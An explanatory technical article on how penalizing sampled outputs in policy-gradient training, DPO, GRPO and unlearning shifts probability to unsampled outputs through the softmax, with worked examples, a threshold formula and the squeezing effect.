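# How penalizing sampled outputs redistributes probability to outputs that were never sampled

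## Sampling, softmax and the policy-gradient update

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text and writes by repeatedly drawing from those probabilities. After training the model on large amounts of text, developers adjust it further, often by scoring its answers to questions and making the low-scoring ones less likely. Because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, a training step that takes probability away from one answer adds it to others, which usually nobody has generated or scored.

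Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) give a small example in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. A model gets a mathematical word problem whose correct answer is 7. It generates "6", an automatic checker returns a score of −1, and the training step lowers the probability of "6". Both "7" and "2" become more likely, though the model produced neither on that attempt. The score marks "6" as wrong but carries no information about "7" or "2", so the mathematics of the update and the model's existing probabilities determine which answers gain probability.

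### From logits to responses

Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. DistilGPT2, a small older model, chooses among about 50,000 tokens at every position. The model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing the result by the sum of all the exponentials.

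p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(w))

Here z(v) is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary. If there were only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials would be 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so only the differences between logits matter. Every logit appears in the denominator, so no token's probability can change while all the others stay the same. An exponential is never zero, so every token keeps some probability, however small.

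The model draws a token, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is then the product of its token probabilities, each one conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it, as Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, write it:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The product of a response's token probabilities shrinks quickly as the response gets longer. If a response has 100 tokens and the model assigns each a probability of 90%, the whole response has a probability of about 1 in 38,000. Almost any long response is therefore improbable in its exact wording, even when it is typical of what the model writes.

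"Output" can mean a token at one position or a whole response. Probabilities sum to one over the possible tokens at each position, and also over all possible responses if generation always stops, which a maximum length guarantees. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so a step that lowers it works through the softmax at each position.

### The policy-gradient rule

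Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, and tries to raise its average reward. The reward is a number that expresses how good a response is. It may come from a checker, as in the case above, or from a reward model, a second network that developers have trained to predict human judgments. The usual way to raise the average is the policy gradient, which goes back to the REINFORCE algorithm that Williams published in 1992:

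∇J = E[ (R(x, y) − b) × ∇ log π(y | x) ]

J is the average reward, and E is an average over prompts and the responses the model samples. The term ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction of change in the model's parameters that raises the log-probability of y fastest. It is multiplied by the advantage, R − b, which sets how far to move and whether to move along that direction or against it. R is the reward, and b is the baseline, a reference reward that is often the average over a group of samples. An update with a positive advantage pushes the log-probability of the response up, and one with a negative advantage, called a penalty, pushes it down.

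The formula is an average over all possible responses, but training can only estimate it from a few. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) explains that such estimates are noisy because the gradient for one response adds up contributions from thousands of tokens, most of which have nothing to do with the reward. Subtracting a baseline reduces the noise and leaves the expected update unchanged, provided that the baseline does not depend on the response it is applied to. The mean of a group that includes the response itself breaks this condition, but Han and Hu show that in the basic case this only scales the expected update by (G − 1)/G for a group of G responses, which the learning rate absorbs.

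A response is penalized when its reward is below the baseline. Suppose a model gives eight responses to one question, and two are correct and earn a reward of 1 while the other six earn 0. With the group mean of 0.25 as the baseline, each correct response has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25. Without a baseline, the wrong responses would have produced no update because their reward was 0. With graded rewards, even a fairly good response is penalized if the group's mean reward is higher.

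The weight in front of the gradient does not depend on how probable the sampled response was. Osband (2026), in *Delightful Policy Gradient*, regards this as a flaw because a rare action with a negative advantage can distort the update disproportionately. In practice, the average runs over the responses in the batch, so an unsampled response contributes no term. Its probability changes only through the parameters and softmax denominators it shares with sampled responses.

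### On-policy and off-policy training

The formula assumes that the responses are sampled from the current model. Training on such responses is called on-policy, while training on responses from another source or an older version of the model is called off-policy.

Zhu and colleagues describe their reinforcement learning as on-policy, meaning that the model is trained on its own samples. In each round they drew 8 responses to each of 1,024 prompts. Large-scale training follows this principle less strictly. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes generating a large batch of responses and splitting it into smaller ones for successive updates, so the later updates change a model that already differs from the one that wrote the responses. Developers also generate text with one program and compute gradients with another, and the two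 can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical parameters. For these reasons Han and Hu call the typical implementation off-policy. The standard correction, importance sampling, multiplies each term by the ratio of the current model's probability to the sampling model's probability, and most systems cap or clip that ratio to keep it from becoming too large.

DeepSeek's engineers treated staleness as a bigger problem for penalties than for rewards. They discard a response with a negative advantage if the current model gives its tokens much lower probability, on average, than the sampling model did, but they keep equally stale responses with a positive advantage. They reasoned that a model learns most from its own mistakes and that stale mistakes can destabilize it. *CARM* (2026) tested this one-sided rule on Qwen3.5-9B, a mid-sized open model. Discarding stale responses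 of either sign led to a score of 75.6% on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 60.3% when only the penalized ones were discarded. On a programming benchmark, the scores were 50.6% and 42.2%. The test covered only one model and measured staleness differently from DeepSeek, but the results are evidence against the idea that staleness is a problem only for penalties.

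### Three methods that apply penalties

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) expresses most common training methods as the gradient of a token's log-probability multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the method. A negative coefficient is a penalty. Ordinary fine-tuning on example texts never penalizes anything because its coefficient is always 1, but three families of methods routinely produce negative coefficients.

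Direct preference optimization (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) replaces the reward model and the sampling loop with a single loss, computed on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which a human judge preferred. The gradient raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight that grows as the model shifts probability towards the rejected response relative to a frozen reference copy. Because the pairs come from a fixed dataset, the penalties become more off-policy as training proceeds, and they are off-policy from the start if the developer reuses somebody else's data.

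Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of responses to each question and uses their average reward as the baseline. *DeepSeekMath*, which introduced it, sampled 64 responses per question and calculated each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from its reward and dividing by the standard deviation. *DeepSeek-V3.2* later left out the division. *CRAFT* (2026), a paper on mobile radio networks, describes GRPO as the de facto choice for training models to reason. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that a group that is entirely right or entirely wrong produces no update, because every advantage is zero. GRPO therefore penalizes wrong answers only on questions the model sometimes answers correctly.

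Unlearning tries to remove particular knowledge or behavior from a trained model, such as the ability to reproduce a certain text. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses the sign of the fine-tuning gradient for that text (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025, *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*). The developer usually knows in advance which texts to remove, called the forget set, and uses a retain set of other texts to protect the abilities the model should keep. Each text in the forget set gets a constant coefficient of −1, with no reward or baseline, and the model itself may never have generated these texts.

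A model can be trained without penalizing wrong answers. *DeepSeekMath* also tested a method that samples from the current model, discards the wrong answers and reinforces all the correct ones equally. GRPO did better than this method on two benchmarks with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalties because GRPO also varied how strongly it reinforced the correct answers.

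### What "never sampled" can mean

An output can be missing from training in more than one sense, and arguments about unseen outputs tend to slide between them.

In the mildest sense, an output is unsampled if it is absent from the current batch. When a model gives eight responses to a prompt, every other response is unsampled for that update, including many that will be sampled and graded in the next round. An output that is absent from the whole run is never graded, so its probability changes only as a side effect of updates on other outputs. Still other outputs are so improbable that no run of feasible length would sample them.

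*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the chance that an output with probability s appears at least once in n independent samples as 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ, so an output with s far below 1/n will rarely appear. An output with a probability of one in a thousand has a 0.8% chance of appearing in a batch of eight. If the prompt comes up a hundred times during training, for 800 samples in all, the chance rises to 55%. For an output with a probability of one in a billion, the chance over the same 800 samples is less than one in a million. Sampling can't measure probabilities this low. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) notes that the count is almost always zero, which makes 10⁻¹⁰ look the same as 10⁻²⁰.

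This calculation holds s fixed, but s changes during training. An output that was too improbable to be sampled at the start can gain probability as a side effect of other updates until the model begins to sample it, and the reward then applies to it directly. Wu and colleagues call this movement from negligible to observable probability "empirical support diffusion". It is possible because the softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. Some training set-ups add a hard cut, as DeepSeek's does by sampling only from the most probable tokens at each position to keep extremely unlikely ones out of the training data. A token below the cut cannot appear in that data however long the run lasts, though a user who later samples without the cut can still get that token.

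Whether an output counts as never sampled also depends on whether "output" means one exact wording or a kind of response. By the 1-in-38,000 arithmetic above, nearly every exact long response is missing from nearly every run, but the kind of response it belongs to, such as an insult or a correct proof, may appear in every batch.

### What sampling leaves to side effects

Policy-gradient training acts directly on a bad response only when the model samples it. Zhao and colleagues name two indirect ways its probability can still fall. The probability of other samples may rise, which leaves less for the bad response because probabilities sum to one, or a penalty on a similar response may generalize to it. Both can fail, and the first can have the opposite effect, because penalizing a sampled response shifts probability to other responses, which may include the unsampled bad one.

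Rare failures matter because deployed models answer so many queries. A failure that occurs once in a million responses would occur about a thousand times in a billion queries, and a test of a few thousand samples would probably miss it. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) makes the same point about events with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, which naive sampling cannot practically measure and which large-scale use can turn into "eventual certainties".

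Zhao and colleagues measured this exactly in a small experiment. They trained DistilGPT2 on the single prompt "This man is a", limited its responses to two tokens, and defined a bad response as one containing a word from a list made up mostly of swear words. With responses this short, they could compute the total probability of all bad responses without sampling. Standard reinforcement learning reduced that total quickly at first but then made little further progress, because the model now rarely produced a bad response to penalize. The unseen bad responses kept some probability but did not come to dominate. A second version of the training also penalized low-reward responses found by another model, and it reduced the total much further. The average reward was nearly identical in both versions, so the usual measure of success did not reveal the difference.

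## What one penalty does to every other output

Penalties are easiest to analyze when a model makes a single choice, such as one token at one position, and training can change each output's logit independently. Training can't do this in a real language model, because all the logits depend on the same parameters. But the softmax is the same, and in the simplified case we can work out with a few lines of algebra which outputs gain probability from a penalty and which lose it.

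### The one-step formula

Suppose the model samples output a and the training step penalizes it. The step lowers log p(a), which equals the logit z(a) minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator. A step can lower this quantity by reducing z(a) or by raising the other logits, which makes the denominator larger. Gradient descent does both, and it moves each logit in proportion to its influence on log p(a). Li (2025), in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, derives the changes for a learning rate η and an advantage A. For a penalty of size |A| they are:

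Δz(a) = −η|A| × (1 − p(a))

Δz(i) = +η|A| × p(i), for every other output i

The logits of likely outputs rise most because these outputs make up most of the softmax denominator. Raising their logits therefore lowers the probability of the penalized output a more than raising the logits of unlikely outputs by the same amount.

A higher logit does not guarantee a higher probability, since the denominator changes too. *F-GRPO* (2026), a paper on a variant of GRPO, records the general rule for small steps:

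Δp(i) = p(i) × (Δz(i) − m)

Here m is the average change over all the logits, with each output weighted by its probability. An output gains only if its logit rises by more than m. For a penalty, the unpenalized outputs contribute η|A| times the sum of their squared probabilities to m, and the penalized output contributes −η|A| × p(a) × (1 − p(a)). The total simplifies to η|A| × (S − p(a)), where S is the collision probability, the sum of the squared probabilities of all outputs. Putting this into the rule gives the change in every other output:

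Δp(i) = η|A| × p(i) × (p(i) + p(a) − S)

The penalized output's probability changes by −η|A| × p(a) × (1 − 2p(a) + S). The last bracket equals (1 − p(a))² plus the squared probabilities of the other outputs, so it is always positive and the penalized output's probability falls.

S is the chance that two independent samples from the model are the same. It is 1/n if the model has n equally likely outputs, and it approaches 1 as the probability of one output approaches 1.

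At least two groups published this formula in 2026. RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*, derived it to explain why a model benefits from knowing several ways to solve a problem. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, needed it for on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes text and a teacher model's probabilities determine the advantage of each token. In their tests, the formula's predictions closely matched actual updates to random distributions over 100 tokens.

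### The threshold

Output i gains probability if its current probability is above S − p(a) and loses probability if it is below. Zhang and colleagues call this threshold the "watershed".

S is the average of the outputs' probabilities, weighted by those same probabilities, so it can't exceed the highest one. If the step penalizes the most likely output, p(a) is therefore at least S, and every other output gains probability, including those the model would almost never produce. If the step penalizes any other output, the most likely output gains. Zhang and colleagues prove both results. When p(a) is below S, any output whose probability is below S − p(a) loses probability, even if it was never sampled or graded.

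*Beyond the Sampled Token* (Peng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) expresses the same idea in terms of rank. Penalizing the top-ranked token can flatten the distribution, while penalizing a lower-ranked one can push probability towards the top. The paper's training method strengthens the penalty on a token in a wrong answer only if that token was the model's top choice. Rank is a good guide but not the exact condition. If the top output has 35%, another has 33% and thousands of rare outputs share the rest, S is about 0.23. Penalizing the 33% output raises all the others, even though it isn't the top choice.

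### An example with four outputs

Suppose a model completes "The weather today is" with "sunny" (60%), "rainy" (30%), "foggy" (9%) or "purple" (1%). The collision probability is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.0081 + 0.0001 = 0.4582. With η|A| = 0.1, the formula gives these changes, in percentage points:

| Penalized word | "sunny" (60%) | "rainy" (30%) | "foggy" (9%) | "purple" (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sunny" | −1.549 | +1.325 | +0.209 | +0.015 |
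| "rainy" | +2.651 | −2.575 | −0.061 | −0.015 |
| "foggy" | +1.391 | −0.205 | −1.150 | −0.036 |
| "purple" | +0.911 | −0.445 | −0.322 | −0.144 |

Only a penalty on "sunny" raises the probability of every other word, while a penalty on "foggy" raises the probability of "sunny" alone. The penalty on "foggy" raises the logit of "sunny" by 0.06, "rainy" by 0.03 and "purple" by 0.001, and the weighted average change is about 0.037. "Rainy" loses probability because its logit rises by less than that average.

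This qualifies Zhu and colleagues' account of their word problem. They are right that a penalty raises the logit of every other token in proportion to its probability. They conclude that the penalty redistributes probability to the alternatives that were already plausible under the model, but this holds for all the alternatives only if p(a) is high enough. Both "7" and "2" gain probability if "6" was the model's most likely answer, but "2" may lose probability along with "6" if "6" was unlikely.

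Even when a penalty raises every unsampled output, rare ones gain little. Of the 1.55 points that "sunny" loses, "rainy" gets 86% and "purple" gets 1%. The relative growth of each unsampled output is η|A| × (p(i) + p(a) − S), which is always larger for likelier outputs. For an extremely rare output, it is close to η|A| × (p(a) − S), and p(a) − S can't exceed 1/4 because S is at least p(a)². With η|A| = 0.1, a single penalty can therefore raise a one-in-a-billion output to at most about 1.025 in a billion. A penalty of the same size can lower that output by nearly 10% if the model is almost certain of an output other than the penalized one.

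RRV and colleagues analyze the case where several outputs are equally likely and share nearly all the probability. Suppose ten tokens have 9.9% each and thousands of others share the remaining 1%. Penalizing one of the ten makes the probability of each of the other nine grow about a hundred times faster, relative to its current value, than that of a token in the tail. Almost all the freed probability therefore goes to the other nine plausible tokens.

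Repeating a penalty can also reverse its effect on rare outputs. If training keeps penalizing "sunny" in small steps, "purple" first rises from 1% to about 1.1% while "sunny" falls to about 39%. "Rainy" is then the most likely word, and every penalty on "sunny" after that lowers "purple".

### Groups of outputs

People usually care about a kind of output, such as insults, rather than one exact token. *F-GRPO* gives the change in a group's total probability as the sum of its members' changes. For a group that doesn't include a, with total probability Q, the one-step formula then becomes:

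ΔQ = η|A| × (sum of the members' squared probabilities + Q × (p(a) − S))

Because of the squared term, the change in a group's probability depends on how that probability is divided among its members. Suppose the top output has 50%, the penalized output has 40%, and a group has the remaining 10%. If the group is a single output, S is 0.42 and the group gains at a relative rate of 0.08 × η|A|. If it consists of a thousand outputs with 0.01% each, S is 0.41 and the group loses at a relative rate of about 0.01 × η|A|. A behavior that can take a thousand forms therefore responds to the penalty as each rare form does, even though its total probability is 10%.

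### Rewards and penalties over repeated steps

For a single small step, replacing the penalty with a reward reverses the sign of A and of every number in the table. Rewarding "foggy" would therefore lower "sunny" and raise "rainy" and "purple" along with "foggy". Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2022) prove in *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* that a step that raises the log-probability of the best action can lower the average reward, because it may also raise the probability of some poor actions.

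Rewards and penalties have different effects when repeated. Either one moves the sampled output's logit by η|A| × (1 − p(a)). A reward raises p(a), which makes the next step smaller. Li lists the factor 1 − p(a) as 0.9 for an output with a probability of 10% and 0.1 for one at 90%. Repeated rewards eventually move all the probability to the rewarded output, and the updates shrink as p(a) approaches 1.

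A penalty lowers p(a), so the factor grows towards 1 and the next step is at least as strong. Nothing in the formula stops the log-probability from falling. With η|A| = 0.1, a hundred penalties on an output that already has less than 1% would divide its probability by more than 10,000. The penalty also doesn't specify which output should gain probability, as a reward does, so the replacement depends on which outputs are likely at the time.

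A penalty frees less probability as the penalized output becomes rare. Zhang and colleagues show that the output loses between one and two times η|A| × p(a) × (1 − p(a))², which is small for both very rare and very likely outputs. They found the same pattern in language-model training, where tokens of intermediate probability changed most. But even when a penalty frees little probability, it can still shift a lot among the other outputs. In the table, penalizing "purple" frees only 0.14 points, yet "sunny" gains 0.91, and the difference comes from "rainy" and "foggy". As p(a) approaches zero, the formula for the change in p(i) becomes η|A| × p(i) × (p(i) − S), so the penalty mainly moves probability from outputs with probability below S to outputs above it. Ren and Sutherland (2025) named this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, and the next section examines it.

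Osband proposes weakening these penalties by multiplying each update by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the advantage and on how improbable the sampled action was. The number is near 1 for a rare action that did well and near 0 for a rare action that did badly. For an action with a probability of 1% and an advantage of −1, it is about 0.01, which nearly removes the penalty. He argues that the model already rarely takes such an action and gains little from making it even rarer. His argument is about learning efficiency, so a developer may still want to make a rare action rarer if it is dangerous.

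### Rules that choose where the probability goes

The tilt towards likely outputs comes from following the gradient in the logits, and other update rules don't produce it. The simplest alternative multiplies the penalized output's probability by a number below 1, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. Every other output's probability grows by the same factor, so there is no threshold and a penalty can never lower the probability of an unpenalized output.

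This proportional rule is a case of the multiplicative-weights update from online learning. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) notes that the natural policy gradient reduces to multiplicative weights when the policy is a softmax with free logits. The natural gradient rescales the ordinary gradient according to how much each parameter change alters the probabilities, which removes the extra push that likely outputs receive. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) extends the idea to neural networks by using the natural gradient for the step from probabilities to logits and the ordinary gradient from logits to parameters.

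Laroche and Tachet des Combes also arrive at a proportional rule, by a different route. To stop poor actions from rising with the best one, they lower the logits of all the other actions by an equal amount. This keeps the ratios between those actions' probabilities the same, so they all shrink by the same factor.

Learning automata, first studied in the 1960s, are simple decision-makers that store a list of action probabilities and adjust it directly after each success or failure, without logits or gradients. Their update rules explicitly specify where the probability taken from a penalized action goes. *Hierarchical Learning Automata Without a Shared Reinforcement Signal* (Armstrong, 2026) compares three such rules. After a success, all three multiply every probability by 1 − η, where η is the step size, and give the freed amount to the successful action. They differ in what they do after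 a failure.

A linear reward-inaction automaton updates its action probabilities only after a success, so a failure leaves them unchanged. Training a language model only on its correct answers works similarly. The 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning* notes that the automaton always settles on a single action, which may be the wrong one, though a small enough step size makes a wrong choice arbitrarily unlikely.

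Linear reward-penalty instead shrinks all the probabilities after a failure and divides the freed amount equally among the actions that didn't fail. A third rule, proportional reward-penalty, takes probability only from the failed action and divides it among the others in proportion to their current probabilities. Armstrong shows that these two rules are the same for two actions but differ for more.

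The weather example shows how much the choice of rule matters. The table gives the changes in percentage points when each rule takes 0.9 points from "foggy":

| Rule | "sunny" (60%) | "rainy" (30%) | "foggy" (9%) | "purple" (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax policy gradient | +1.09 | −0.16 | −0.90 | −0.03 |
| Proportional reward-penalty | +0.59 | +0.30 | −0.90 | +0.01 |
| Linear reward-penalty | −2.67 | +0.33 | −0.90 | +3.23 |

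Linear reward-penalty more than quadruples the probability of "purple". Equal division may suit an automaton with a handful of reasonable actions, but it would be a poor rule for a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and the same step size of 0.1, one failure would raise a token's probability from one in a billion to about two in a million. The softmax gradient has the opposite bias. It keeps nonsense tokens improbable, but it also takes probability from rare outputs that might have been good.

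### Differentiating p(a) or log p(a)

Published analyses of penalties differentiate either log p(a) or p(a). Li, RRV and colleagues use log p(a), as the formula above does, and so do Zhang and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues use p(a), and Peng and colleagues state their result about penalties in terms of the derivative of p(a). That derivative is p(a) times the derivative of log p(a). The two derivatives point in the same direction, so the threshold is the same, but the derivative of p(a) is much smaller for rare outputs. If an output has a probability of 1%, a penalty based on p(a) is a hundred times weaker than one based on log p(a).

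Laroche and Tachet des Combes show that the extra factor can slow recovery, because it makes the updates tiny once the action that should recover has become rare. In a problem with two actions, they apply n updates in favor of one action and then count the opposite updates needed to restore the starting probabilities. Recovery takes at least n updates based on p(a), but at most 2 + log(1 + 2ηn)/η updates that raise the log-probability of the better action. For η = 1 and n = 1,000, that is at least 1,000 steps compared with fewer than ten.

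Whether the penalty's effect is scaled by p(a) depends on the training method. A model that samples its own outputs draws a with probability p(a), so this factor appears in the average over many samples, but not in the update for any one sample. GRPO's objective contains the importance-sampling ratio, which equals 1 at the first update, and its derivative there is exactly the derivative of log p(a). A rare token that the model happens to sample therefore gets the full penalty. In gradient ascent on a fixed set of texts, sampling doesn't supply the factor even on average, because training reuses the same texts however improbable they have become.

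Osband's correction restores the factor for an individual sample. When the advantage is −1, his multiplier is p(a)/(1 + p(a)), which is nearly p(a) for a rare action.

### Optimizers and shared parameters

The formula assumes plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with adaptive optimizers such as AdamW, which rescale the gradient for each parameter. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (2026) studies an extreme version, sign descent, which uses only the sign of each parameter's gradient and moves every parameter by the same amount. In a toy model with one free logit per token, trained on text in the ordinary way, plain gradient descent lowers the logit of a token missing from the batch in proportion to the token's probability, while sign descent lowers it by the same amount however rare the token is.

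If a batch contained a single penalty, sign descent would raise all the other logits equally, so the other outputs would gain in proportion to their probabilities and the threshold would disappear. The threshold therefore depends on the optimizer as well as on the softmax. This doesn't show that AdamW prevents squeezing, because an actual optimizer acts on the network's weights and not directly on logits.

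Shared parameters are a bigger complication. Zhang and colleagues measured whether the log-probability of each sampled token moved in the direction of its advantage after a training step. With free logits it always does if the step is small, but in their language models it did so only about half the time. When they updated the model on a single position, the token moved in the right direction close to 100% of the time, and this rate fell as they added more positions. The updates at other positions were often strong enough to cancel or reverse the effect of a token's own update.

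A few positions can have much more influence than the rest. In one batch, an end-of-text token with an advantage of −22.5 accounted for 32% of all the influence that 200 selected positions had on one another. Summing the influences from all positions predicted the actual changes well, so the first-order method still worked, but the free-logit formula covers only one term of that sum. These experiments used distillation, which can reward one token and penalize the next. In GRPO, all the tokens of a response have the same advantage, so the figure of one half may not apply.

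### From tokens to responses

A penalty on a whole response penalizes each of its tokens, given the tokens before it. Responses that begin the same way share their first token choices, a structure Armstrong also describes in trees of learning automata. An unsampled response therefore loses probability at the tokens it shares with the penalized one, but it can gain probability at the first token where they differ.

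Suppose a model completes "My neighbor is" with two words. The first is "very" or "quite", each with a probability of 50%. The second is "rude" (90%) or "kind" (10%), whichever word came first. The model writes "very rude", and training penalizes the response with η|A| = 0.1. The penalty also changes the probability of "very kind", which the model didn't write and which started at 5%. At the first position, the penalty lowers the probability of "very" by 5% of its value. At the second, it lowers the probability of "rude" after "very" and raises that of "kind" by 1.8% of its value. Together, these changes lower the probability of "very kind" by about 3.2%, from 5% to 4.84%.

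Different starting probabilities can reverse the result. If "very" had started at 90% and each word after it at 50%, the penalty would lower "very" to about 89.8% and raise "kind" to 52.5%, so "very kind" would rise from 45% to about 47%. An unsampled response gains most when the model was nearly certain of the tokens it shares with the penalized response and undecided at the point where the two diverge.

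The one-step formula gives the wrong answer here if applied to whole responses. In the original case, the four possible responses have probabilities of 45%, 45%, 5% and 5%, and S is 0.41. The formula would predict that "very kind" gains 0.9%, but it actually loses 3.2%. The formula holds for each choice of token, so the effect on a response is the sum of the effects at each token along its path.

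"Quite rude" gains the most in the original case. It shares only the prompt with the penalized response, and its probability rises by 5%, from 45% to about 47%, because the penalty shifts probability from "very" to "quite". A real network would probably also make "rude" less likely after "quite", since the two contexts are so similar. But the penalty lowers the probability of "rude" after "very" by only 0.2%, because the model already gave that word a high probability. Even if "rude" became 0.2% less likely after "quite" too, "quite rude" would still gain almost 5%, and the combined probability of "very rude" and "quite rude" would fall only from 90% to 89.8%.

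## The squeezing effect of penalties on unlikely outputs

Ren and Sutherland noticed that after long DPO training, all the responses they were tracking had become less probable. While trying to find out where the probability had gone, they arrived at the squeezing effect, in which penalizing an unlikely output mainly raises the probability of the most likely one.

### What the proof covers

Ren and Sutherland proved that, in a classifier that computes its logits from fixed input features, penalizing an output always lowers its probability and always raises the probability of the most likely of the other outputs.

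The second result follows from the logit changes in the previous section. The logit of the most likely other output rises at least as much as any other logit, while the penalized output's logit falls. The exponential of the most likely other output's logit therefore grows by a larger factor than the softmax denominator, so that output's probability rises. This argument works for a step of any size, whereas the threshold formula holds only for small steps.

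The paper's summary lists as a guarantee that the freed probability goes "largely" to the most likely output, but the proof shows only that this output gains some probability. The paper also shows that if all outputs start out equally likely, the unpenalized ones share the gain equally.

Likely outputs tend to gain probability and unlikely ones tend to lose it. The squeezing effect tends to be stronger when the model concentrates its probability on a few outputs, and when the penalized output is less likely. Both conditions raise the threshold S − p(a), so fewer outputs lie above it. These trends have exceptions. If two outputs have 49% each and the step penalizes a rare third one, S is about 0.48 and both leading outputs gain.

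### A classifier with 50 classes

Ren and Sutherland illustrated the effect with a single penalty step on a classifier with 50 classes and five randomly generated features. They varied the starting distribution and the class they penalized.

The distribution was nearly flat at first, with each of the 50 classes having a probability of about 2%. The penalty sharply reduced the chosen class's probability and spread the lost probability evenly over the other 49.

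Next they used a distribution with most of its probability on classes 5 to 11, and penalized class 11, the most likely. The freed probability went mainly to classes 6, 9 and 10, which were already likely, and the unlikely classes hardly changed. This is roughly what happens when a model samples a typical response and training penalizes it.

Finally, Ren and Sutherland kept the same distribution and penalized class 42, which had a probability of about 10⁻⁵. The probability of class 11 rose a lot, and the probability of every other class fell, including 6, 9 and 10. Class 42 could lose at most 0.001 percentage points, so nearly all of class 11's gain came from classes that the step had not penalized. The pattern was even clearer with 1,000 classes, though they note that the effective step may also have been larger in that test.

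Repeating the penalty makes the effect much bigger. In the weather example from the previous section, thirty penalties on "purple" with η|A| = 0.1 would raise "sunny" from 60% to about 89%. "Purple" started at 1%, so at most one of those 29 percentage points comes from it. The rest come from "rainy", which falls from 30% to about 9%, and "foggy", which falls from 9% to less than 2%.

### Where the probability went in DPO

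To look for squeezing in language models, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion. These open models are very small by current standards. The training data were 5,000 preference pairs from each of two public datasets, Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback.

Nobody can track every possible response, so they chose 500 training prompts and tracked several kinds of response to each, including the preferred and rejected responses, ChatGPT's rephrasings of both, answers to unrelated questions, random English sentences, and the preferred response with its words shuffled. Most of these texts never appeared in training.

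During DPO, almost all of these responses lost probability. The preferred response fell more slowly than the rejected one, so the gap between them kept widening as intended. Rephrasings of the preferred response also fell more slowly than rephrasings of the rejected one. DPO therefore extended the preference to similar texts it had not trained on, but mostly by lowering the probability of some less than others.

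The probability moved to the model's most likely tokens. Ren and Sutherland summed the log-probability of the most likely token at each position in the preferred response. This total rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs (passes through the data), which corresponds to a probability about 5 × 10²¹ times higher. Ordinary fine-tuning, which directly rewards the preferred response, raised that response's log-probability only from −130 to −90.

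This total shows that the distributions became much more peaked, but not that the token ranked first at the start always stayed first. The top token is identified anew at each measurement, so a different token may have taken first place during training. Each top token is also predicted from the preceding words of the preferred response, not from the earlier top tokens, so the top tokens may not form fluent text when strung together.

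A comparison with ordinary fine-tuning links the change to the penalties. When Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned a model on preferred responses and then switched to DPO at the same learning rate, the probabilities of the tracked responses began to fall much faster. They fell faster after ten epochs of fine-tuning than after one. Longer fine-tuning makes the model's distributions more peaked and the rejected responses less likely, so this result is consistent with both trends but doesn't separate their effects.

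### Why the rewards don't cancel the squeeze

The proof leaves out the reward that DPO pairs with each penalty. At a position where the two responses share all the preceding text, the reward and the penalty have equal weight. The logit of the preferred response's next token rises, and that of the rejected response's next token falls. The effects on every other token's logit cancel exactly, so the squeezing effect does not occur at that position.

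Ren (2025) points out in his doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, that the cancellation weakens once the responses diverge. If one response begins "I think" and the other "I don't believe", the contexts are the same up to the choice between "think" and "don't". At later positions, the reward and the penalty act on different contexts, and long responses have many such positions.

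Ren tested this on a toy model that predicts each token from the one before it, with a vocabulary of 16 tokens. He trained it on random sequences, rewarding some and penalizing others of equal length. With rewards alone, the model's distributions became flatter, because each reward raised the probability of a different token. With equally strong penalties added, the distributions became more peaked, because the penalties kept pushing probability towards whichever token was already most likely. The sequences were random, so the model can't have become more confident by learning which tokens were better.

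### Why off-policy pairs invite squeezing

A model's own samples consist mostly of tokens it gives a fairly high probability. A standard DPO dataset contains responses written by people or other models, which often include words the model being trained would rarely choose, so the penalties fall on unlikely tokens from the start. Ren and Sutherland argue that this partly explains why DPO on a model's own samples often works better. But *SPS* (2026) describes squeezing in reinforcement learning as well, so sampling from the model doesn't remove the problem.

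A fixed dataset also makes the problem worse over time, because each epoch penalizes responses that the previous one has already made less likely.

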